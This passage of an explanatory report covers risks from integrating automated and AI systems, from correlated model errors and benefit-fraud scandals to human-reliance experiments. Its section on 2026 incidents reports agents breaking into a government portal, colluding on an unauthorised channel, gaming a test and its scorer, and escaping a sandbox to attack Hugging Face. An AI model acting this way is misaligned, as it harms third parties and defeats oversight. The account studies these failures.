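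In the conflict example, each agent may be serving its owner faithfully. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning every agent with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent such failures. They also name seven factors that make failures more likely, including private information, feedback loops and the difficulty of making credible promises.

These failures are hard to find in advance because developers mostly test systems in isolation. The stock agent could pass every test of how it adjusts orders to expected deliveries. Its designers would discover the problem only if they tested it with a payment agent that had sent the wrong amount.

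### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He focused on systems whose parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. These systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one event follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for people to step in.

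A system with only one of these two properties may be manageable. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but most of its problems are not urgent. Engineers can foresee most of the ways a dam might fail, although the failure itself can be quick. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if everyone is competent and careful. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

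The payment chain has both properties. Nobody foresaw that a misread invoice would cancel three months of orders, and the cancellations went out before anyone could ask about them. The company could loosen the coupling by holding large payments and cancellations for a day. This would give the clerk time to investigate, even though the agents would be no more capable than before.

Perrow also thought that such systems need contradictory kinds of management. Because they are tightly coupled, they need central control, so that everyone responds immediately in the same way. But they also need people on the spot who are free to improvise when unforeseen interactions occur.

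Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations operate hazardous systems for years with very few serious accidents, citing their studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other cases. They attributed the good record to constant training, honest reporting of mistakes, letting the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency, and redundancy (having more than one person or device do the same job). Perrow's defenders reply that backups add new interactions and can hide a fault until several have accumulated.

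The safety record of air travel makes the objection hard to dismiss. But those organisations developed their habits over decades, while a company can connect a new agent in an afternoon. Redundancy also protects a system less when the backups tend to fail in the same cases.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose three AI systems check the company's payments, and each misses 10 per cent of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.1 per cent get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same errors, 10 per cent get past, and the second and third checkers catch nothing the first missed. The table shows these cases and two others for 1,000 errors, of which each checker misses 100.

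| How the three checkers' misses overlap | Errors that all three miss |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 |
| Any two checkers share ten misses, and these are the same ten for every pair | 10 |
| All are blind to the same 40 errors, and each misses 60 others at random | About 40 |
| They are identical | 100 |

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

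Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement depends on how attractive the wrong options are. Many people also give the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. The rates Kim and colleagues report also cover only cases where both models were wrong, so they don't show how often a second checker would miss what the first one missed.

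Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured joint failures more directly. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated an answer as correct if it matched the one most of 100 people had chosen. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

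Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6.

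The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have reached about 94 per cent by voting. Even when all nine members gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in 11, so a manager shouldn't treat unanimity as proof. But the test deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, and an answer marked wrong was sometimes one that a minority of people had given. People's errors overlap as well. Kohli estimates that human annotators' votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions.

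A company that compares its checkers only two at a time can underestimate how often they all miss the same error. In the second row of the table, any two checkers miss ten of the same errors, the number expected by chance. But all three also miss ten of the same errors, ten times as many as expected if they were independent.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. No vote among them could therefore have been right on more than 94.8 per cent. The finding rests on only 17 such problems, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0 and 8.1 per cent.

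An incorrect answer key would also make every model seem to fail at once. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less affected by extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared errors by only about 5 per cent.

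A majority vote among models can also reject a correct answer that some of them gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A lawyer who sees only the majority's answer misses the disagreement that could prompt them to look up the law.

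Checkers that work in different ways seem to share fewer mistakes. *Theoria* (2026) compares a method that examines reasoning step by step with two that judge a solution as a whole. At least one of the three made a mistake on 15 problems, but all three were wrong on only two of those. Fifteen is a small number, and a user would still have to decide which checker to believe when they disagreed. Even so, the company would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from another brand of model.

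The pattern that Kim and colleagues found also reduces the benefit of better models. Suppose an upgrade cuts an agent's error rate from 10 to 4 per cent, but the share of errors that an AI checker misses rises from 30 to 60 per cent. Undetected errors then fall from 3 to 2.4 per cent of the agent's work, a reduction of only 20 per cent, even though the agent makes 60 per cent fewer errors.

Overlap between models can also leave people with fewer alternatives than they appear to have. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. The models may have correctly rejected some of these applicants as unsuitable. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same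 way, applying to 20 employers gives that person far fewer than 20 independent chances.

### A simulated electricity grid

Tapia and colleagues studied what happens when AI spreads through a system whose members must adjust to one another. They adapted an existing game about an electricity grid. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, decide how much to take. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but all lose heavily if supply and demand don't match.

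Operators take turns changing their plans. The probability that an operator chooses option a is

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the option's payoff and the sum covers every option the operator can consider. A high value of T means that it nearly always picks the best option, while a low value makes its choices more random. Bad options are unlikely but possible.

In the main experiment, operators with AI could consider every option, while the others could consider only small changes to their current plans. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to between one and 12 operators of each type, and ran 50 games of 1,000 turns each at every level.

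With three AI-enabled operators of each type, the grid quickly approached the best possible result and stayed there. With more AI-enabled operators, it improved even faster but became unstable, and a growing number of runs settled into a much worse state. The operators without AI had served as a buffer. If each operator can add only five units at a time, a mistake of five units takes one turn to correct. But if one operator suddenly cuts production by 80 units, the others need 16 turns to make up the loss, and another operator may make a large mistake in the meantime.

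Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could undermine the grid's efficiency when its possible actions are unconstrained, a significant proportion of operators use it, and inefficient decisions sometimes occur. In the game, where an ideal score was close to zero, the inefficient state scored about −4.5 million. The grid scored about −970,000 when all operators, including those with AI, could make only small changes, but did better, at about −16,000, when a few AI-enabled operators were unrestricted.

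The simulation supports the idea that integration can create a risk that no single operator has. It is much weaker evidence about AI itself, because what Tapia and colleagues call AI in this experiment is just a wider choice of actions. When they ran the original game, in which every operator has that wider choice and none is labelled as AI, many runs drifted into the same bad state.

They also tested AI that made operators faster, more reliably connected or better at choosing among options, and none of these advantages caused the collapse. But they added only one advantage at a time, so they did not test an operator that both considered every option and chose better among them, though a grid company would presumably want both.

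The game doesn't model overloaded lines or cascading blackouts, so it can't show whether the power would go out. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game's published results, and their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

### Where connections help people

The grid's operators fail to recover because each acts separately, and none can make a large enough correction alone. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority might help the grid recover by changing several operators' plans at once, in which case the remedy would be more integration.

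Connecting systems can also give people information they lack. The benefits official cannot tell that the tax register has merged two people with the same name. If her software compared that record with the housing register and showed her two addresses, she would have a reason to investigate. The same link would do harm if the software resolved the conflict itself and showed her only the result.

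*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a control room tool used by an electricity transmission company. The tool gives engineers evidence for and against a range of options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to use their expertise and discourage them from relying on the tool too much or too little.

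In air traffic management, some automated planning happens up to seven days before a flight, which gives staff ample time to review the recommendations. These systems combine a great deal of data without tightly linking the analysis to the action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe how such tools should work but do not measure whether operators make better decisions with them.

Integration can also give a company one place to stop a process. If every payment passes through a single gateway that holds anything above $10,000 for a day, the clerk has a day to compare the $48,000 payment with its invoice. The stock agent has no completed payment to act on, so the orders stay in place. But a fault in the gateway would stop every payment, and if its only switch also stopped the staff's wages, a manager might hesitate to use it. Separate switches would let her stop supplier payments without stopping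 wages.

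## Cases in which automated systems displaced human judgement

Being able to turn off a system protects people only if those in control are willing to do it. Officials in Michigan and Australia ran automated benefit systems that wrongly accused people or billed them for debts they didn't owe. They could have stopped these systems at any time, but took nearly two years to do so in Michigan and more than four in Australia. Both systems followed simple fixed rules, so they weren't AI in the modern sense, and they were plainly worse at the job than a trained clerk.

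### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud (FOX 17, 2016). It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later re-examined some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93 per cent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this figure applies to cases the computer had decided.

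A common cause was faulty averaging. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017), which ran the system, said that 72 per cent of the findings it reversed in a later review came from spreading wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. A clerk could clear her with one call to her former employer.

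The 93 per cent is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims. When fraud is rare, that share can be high even if the test is fairly accurate, as with the doctor's alarms about a rare disease. Such an alarm can be a good reason to look at a file, but Michigan's agency treated it as a finding of fraud.

In the later review, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases by May 2017 and overturned 47.5 per cent of those (6,872). The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of these claimants may have been working, but the agency had never shown that they were.

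Human involvement seems to have reduced the errors, though not by enough. According to press reports of the completed review in August 2017, 85 per cent of the findings were wrong in 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone, compared with 44 per cent in 22,589 cases where staff played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference.

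Claimants had the strongest reason to object but often didn't know what they were accused of. A state audit in 2016 found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that MiDAS sent people a questionnaire, gave them ten days to answer and treated a failure to respond as evidence of fraud.

The agency's managers had far more time and information. In August 2015 they stopped the software from deciding fraud cases automatically and gave those decisions to trained staff. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, as it announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Dale (2023), then the agency's director, wrote that work on a $78 million replacement for the software had begun only the year before. Michigan therefore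 ended the system's authority to make fraud findings about seven years before work on replacing it began. That is good evidence that an organisation can change a system's autonomy separately from its capability.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake with annual incomes. Its Robodebt scheme, which sought to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, relied heavily on income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. She actually earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while claiming benefits.

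The trade publication Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). It later reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Because the government cancelled these debts without working out who had owed money, it is hard to calculate an error rate comparable with Michigan's.

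People who received a debt notice could contest it, but the department made this difficult. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't explain how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. To meet the demand for help, the department hired temporary staff who lacked the necessary expertise. It also refused to review some debts without payslips or bank statements, which in 2016 could mean finding a payslip from five years earlier.

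Those in charge had ample warning. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

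The government had a financial reason not to look closely. Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. If properly checking each of 400,000 cases had taken two hours, the checks would have required 500 years of one person's work, at 1,600 hours a year. At A$100,000 per year of work, that would have cost about A$50 million, which the government could have afforded fairly easily. The larger cost would have been the lost revenue from debts that the checks showed did not exist.

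Automation changed what people in government could do in Robodebt, even if one sees the scheme as a failure of government in which the software merely followed their instructions. To raise so many debts by hand, the department would have needed hundreds of officials to examine individual files, and some of them would probably have noticed that the sums made no sense. Members of the former government claimed that the system hadn't changed at all, but the commission rejected this as false, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told The New Daily and other media. The commission also held people responsible. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that its sealed chapter, since published, recommended investigations into politicians and public servants, all of which have ended.

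In both schemes, managers gave authority to a system that made poor decisions and removed the people who would have checked them. The systems did not need to deceive anyone or perform well to cause harm. Connecting them to wage or tax records made the harm worse, because one link supplied the same kind of misleading figure for thousands of people. But neither case shows that people would be unable to take back control, since managers could stop the automatic decisions once they wanted to.

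### Patriot missile crews

Soldiers operating an air-defence system have little time to decide whether to fire. The US Army's Patriot system tracks incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and can fire at them automatically. It was far better than any person at intercepting missiles, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British military's board of inquiry found that the system had misclassified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The plane's identification equipment had probably failed, so it sent no signal to correct the mistake. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than on recognising false alarms. The board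 concluded that if the soldiers had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The battery was also poorly connected because much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers couldn't see the wider airspace. More integration could have saved the Tornado by helping them identify whose plane it was.

Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

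In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot missile system's performance in the Iraq war. It described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. This was a poor match for a war in which Iraq launched few missiles and the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With around 60 Patriot units in the field, there were up to 2.5 million possible encounters between a unit and a friendly flight, so an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two or three errors. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

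That recommendation has a drawback. A person who takes 30 seconds to identify an object may save an aircraft's crew, but if the object is a missile, the delay may kill the soldiers below. Patriot was allowed to act so quickly because it outperformed people at a narrow task. The crews needed a way to tell when they were in the kind of war where allowing this was sensible.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

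On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the staffs of two US regulators, reconstructs how this happened.

A large investor decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, when the investor combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

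The rule was dangerous because trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If investors traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If high-speed traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had appeared. Something like this happened on 6 May, when in one 14-second period high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

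The decline in futures stopped when the exchange's automatic safeguard suspended trading for five seconds, which let buyers return. Nobody could have investigated the cause in that time. This simple mechanism worked in a tightly coupled market where human judgement was too slow.

Human checks contributed to the damage elsewhere. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after a sharp price movement so that staff could assess the situation. This was prudent for each firm, but when many of them paused at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few trades went through at a cent or less, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme ones. The programs could do little except trade, but they were able to cause this disruption because they were fast and connected to one another.

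### Commanders who keep the final decision

Armed forces now use AI to advise people as well as to fire weapons. Decision support systems analyse intelligence and recommend actions to a commander, who formally remains in control. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that these systems can shift authority to machines without anyone choosing this. Rival forces speed up their decisions to keep pace with each other, which leaves less time for judgement. She warns that in a nuclear crisis, leaders may feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening.

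Garcia describes a mechanism but doesn't document a crisis in which it operated. The evidence from recent wars is more specific but heavily disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, said the system was known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

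If the officers' account is accurate, they were in the loop. But 20 seconds per file is less than a third of the time the benefits official has for a claim, and allows little more than a glance. The system would also have selected which files they saw. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the military's records.

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that neither armed forces nor companies have ever made human control a standard requirement when they delegate work to machines. For example, F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier keep their hands off the control stick because a computer sets the angle more reliably, and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy's manual tells them to watch closely but to "attempt to remain out of the loop".

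Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) note in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that armed forces have used weapons that need no guidance after launch for more than 70 years, beginning with torpedoes that followed sound. Dozens of countries protect their ships with guns that can shoot down missiles fully autonomously. Nuclear weapons are an important exception, since the United States has committed to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use them.

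But the catapult launch is an easy case for delegation. Engineers know what a good launch looks like, can test the computer on thousands of them, and find out within seconds whether it worked. A commander who receives a list of targets, or a warning that a rival is about to attack, may never find out whether the recommendation was right. Kahn doesn't claim that the two cases are alike, and she regards automation bias as the chief danger, which she wants armed forces to address through testing, training and doctrine. She and Garcia disagree mostly about whether training can keep up with the pressure for speed, and neither offers measurements that would settle it.

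### AI agents in 2026

In the earlier cases, people had given the system its authority or connected it to what it affected. In two incidents in 2026, however, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public product was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed.

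| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff noticed the email during a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirmed that the portal had a security weakness | 88 |

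The agent did all this in about an hour, while people took almost three months to learn of it and confirm how it was possible. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient-level records. It discovered the incident by reviewing "billions" of past agent runs. At one second each, a person would need nearly 32 years without a break to read a billion runs, so OpenAI could not have relied on staff to read them all.

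Services Australia had even less chance to intervene, because it didn't know the agent existed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might not have been discovered without its email, and that the inquiry heard OpenAI's agents had accessed at least five government sites.

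In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents and to set up a regulator, Jose reports for Reuters in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government released the recommendations but not the reviewers' findings about what went wrong, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

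The July incident involved many more agents. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents escaped the environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called their actions an unintended result of trying to solve the test.

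Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, had found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

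OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Its report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Like the managers in Michigan, it had removed a check for a reason that made sense at the time. A test with every safeguard on wouldn't have measured the models' full abilities.

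Hugging Face's security staff noticed many simultaneous attack attempts, some of them clumsy. The company's co-founder Thomas Wolf recalls in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that they soon realised this was no ordinary human attack. They needed AI to understand what had happened, but the safety restrictions on the commercial models they tried first blocked the analysis, so they had to switch to an open model that they could adapt.

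Capability mattered much more in these incidents than in Michigan or Australia. Reaching the portal or Hugging Face required considerable skill at breaking into computers. That skill is narrow and doesn't imply that the agents surpassed people at most things, but it weakens the claim that autonomy and integration are simply permissions that people grant. OpenAI had meant to keep the July agents apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents made both connections themselves. An organisation can't assume that agents with enough of this skill will stay within the limits it sets.

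Observers disagree about how much the incident implies about catastrophic risk. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero. Exame remarks that his figure is a personal judgement and that such an incident doesn't show how often catastrophes will happen. Both points also apply to the investigator's warning.

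### Missing successes and tangled causes

Governments hold inquiries when something has gone badly wrong. They don't investigate a benefits system that pays the right people, or an official who sends back a mistaken draft. If three agencies automated their decisions and caused scandals, we would read the same three reports whether five agencies had automated or 5,000, but the risk for the next agency would be much higher if only five had. The Defense Science Board's estimate of millions of possible encounters is unusual in giving some idea of how often nothing went wrong.

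Some failures may also be missing from the record. Without OpenAI's email, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. In the Hugging Face investigation, some of the agents' activity was not recorded, and the investigators had so many logs that they used other AI agents to help read them.

Even a thorough inquiry can struggle to separate causes that occurred together. The regulators' report on the 2010 crash emphasised the investor's large automatic sale. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders. His orders, the large sale and the high-speed trading may all have contributed, and nobody can repeat the afternoon without one of them to measure its effect. In Australia, a faulty calculation, pressure for savings,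 uninformative letters and inexperienced staff all contributed to the same outcome, so their effects are also hard to separate.

In principle, developers can repeat an agent's test with one safeguard restored or one connection removed. METR, which led the investigation at OpenAI, has called for inquiries into which safeguards were active and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and to require deep access for outside researchers.

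## Tests of safeguards and what the law requires

Researchers can test a safeguard by giving it to one group of people, withholding it from another and comparing their decisions. They have done this for several measures aimed at the user of an AI system. The case for measures aimed at the system itself, such as limits on what it may do, rests more on reasoning and past accidents.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

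A person who sees an AI's answer first may never form her own view. Designers can try to prevent this with a "cognitive forcing function", a feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

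One forcing design asked people to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request. Comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without AI. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
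|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, a small to medium effect (d = 0.36, on much the same scale as Hedges' g). They recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people had lost because of wrong advice.

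They made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those alone would have raised the overall score by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. At face value, these averages imply that people did about five points worse when the AI was right, because they also rejected some good advice.

People who decided first did not do significantly better than those who waited or asked for the suggestion, so committing to an answer may matter less than having some reason to pause. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. The benefits went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thought, and those people liked the designs less.

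Buçinca and colleagues did not measure the added time. A 30-second wait on each of 400 claims would take the benefits official three hours and 20 minutes a day. She would lose less time if she could read each claimant's records while she waited.

Later experiments have found a similar trade-off. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In three experiments, people saw its advice or its similarity ratings only on request, or saw its advice only when it contradicted their first answer. None of these arrangements significantly changed overall accuracy. People who had already given a different answer were less likely to follow the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

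A safeguard that also makes people reject correct advice has a serious drawback when the AI is usually right. At 92.5 per cent accuracy, an AI gives about 12 correct answers for every wrong one. If a safeguard makes people one percentage point more likely to reject correct advice, it must make them more than 12 points more likely to reject wrong advice to keep the number of mistakes the same. A safeguard that increases the number of mistakes may still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more damage than ignoring correct advice.

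One way to reduce this drawback is to slow people down only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that making users consider advice closely when their trust was high improved their final accuracy. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not make them rely on it more appropriately.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, rates the effect of cognitive forcing as positive. But *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Teaching people to slow themselves down has also had mixed results in medicine. It reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals in one trial but not among medical students in another, according to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*.

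There is less evidence on AI agents, which often show users a plan before acting. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

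According to the abstract, the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance. It did significantly better than the question about changed steps, but not significantly better than asking nothing. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, participants who answered it had lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than the control group. Because the two analyses point in opposite directions, a company has little reason to expect that adding such questions to an agent's plan will help.

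### Explanations and warnings

Explanations could help people spot an AI's mistakes, but many only make its answers more convincing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists no effect for example-based explanations, feature-based explanations, or displays of the AI's uncertainty. *Who Does What?* cites a finding that explanations lead people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

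Explanations seem to help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. The benefits official can't easily check a sentence saying that a claimant's income is too high, but she can add up the payslips if the software shows them beside its total.

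An incomplete explanation may also help, because the person has to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 others to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. People can check the answers to both tasks themselves, but they often can't check a forecast or a judgement about someone's honesty.

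Designers can also warn people when they are about to be misled. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example through flattery. Without warnings, people followed its recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. When a second AI model warned people as the manipulation happened, the figure fell to 53.7 per cent. Making people write a response to the warning had no detectable further benefit.

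The warned participants did not report being more aware of manipulation. They made more independent choices without necessarily knowing why, so the warnings may have influenced them much as the chatbot did. *AI Watchdog* therefore recommends independent audits of the monitoring model too. Each group had only 30 people, and nobody had to stay in the hotel they chose.

How an AI presents its advice matters, but no single format is best for everything. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested three formats with 3,793 adults, comparing advice shown by default, advice given on request and advice that encouraged reflection. It found that AI could reduce some biases in people's decisions, but the effect depended on the AI's design and the bias.

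### Planted errors and practice without the system

People who rarely see mistakes become worse at finding them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2005 with a search task that resembled airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Airports counter this by inserting images of fictional weapons among the X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards which were fake. In laboratory experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target, which can also increase false alarms.

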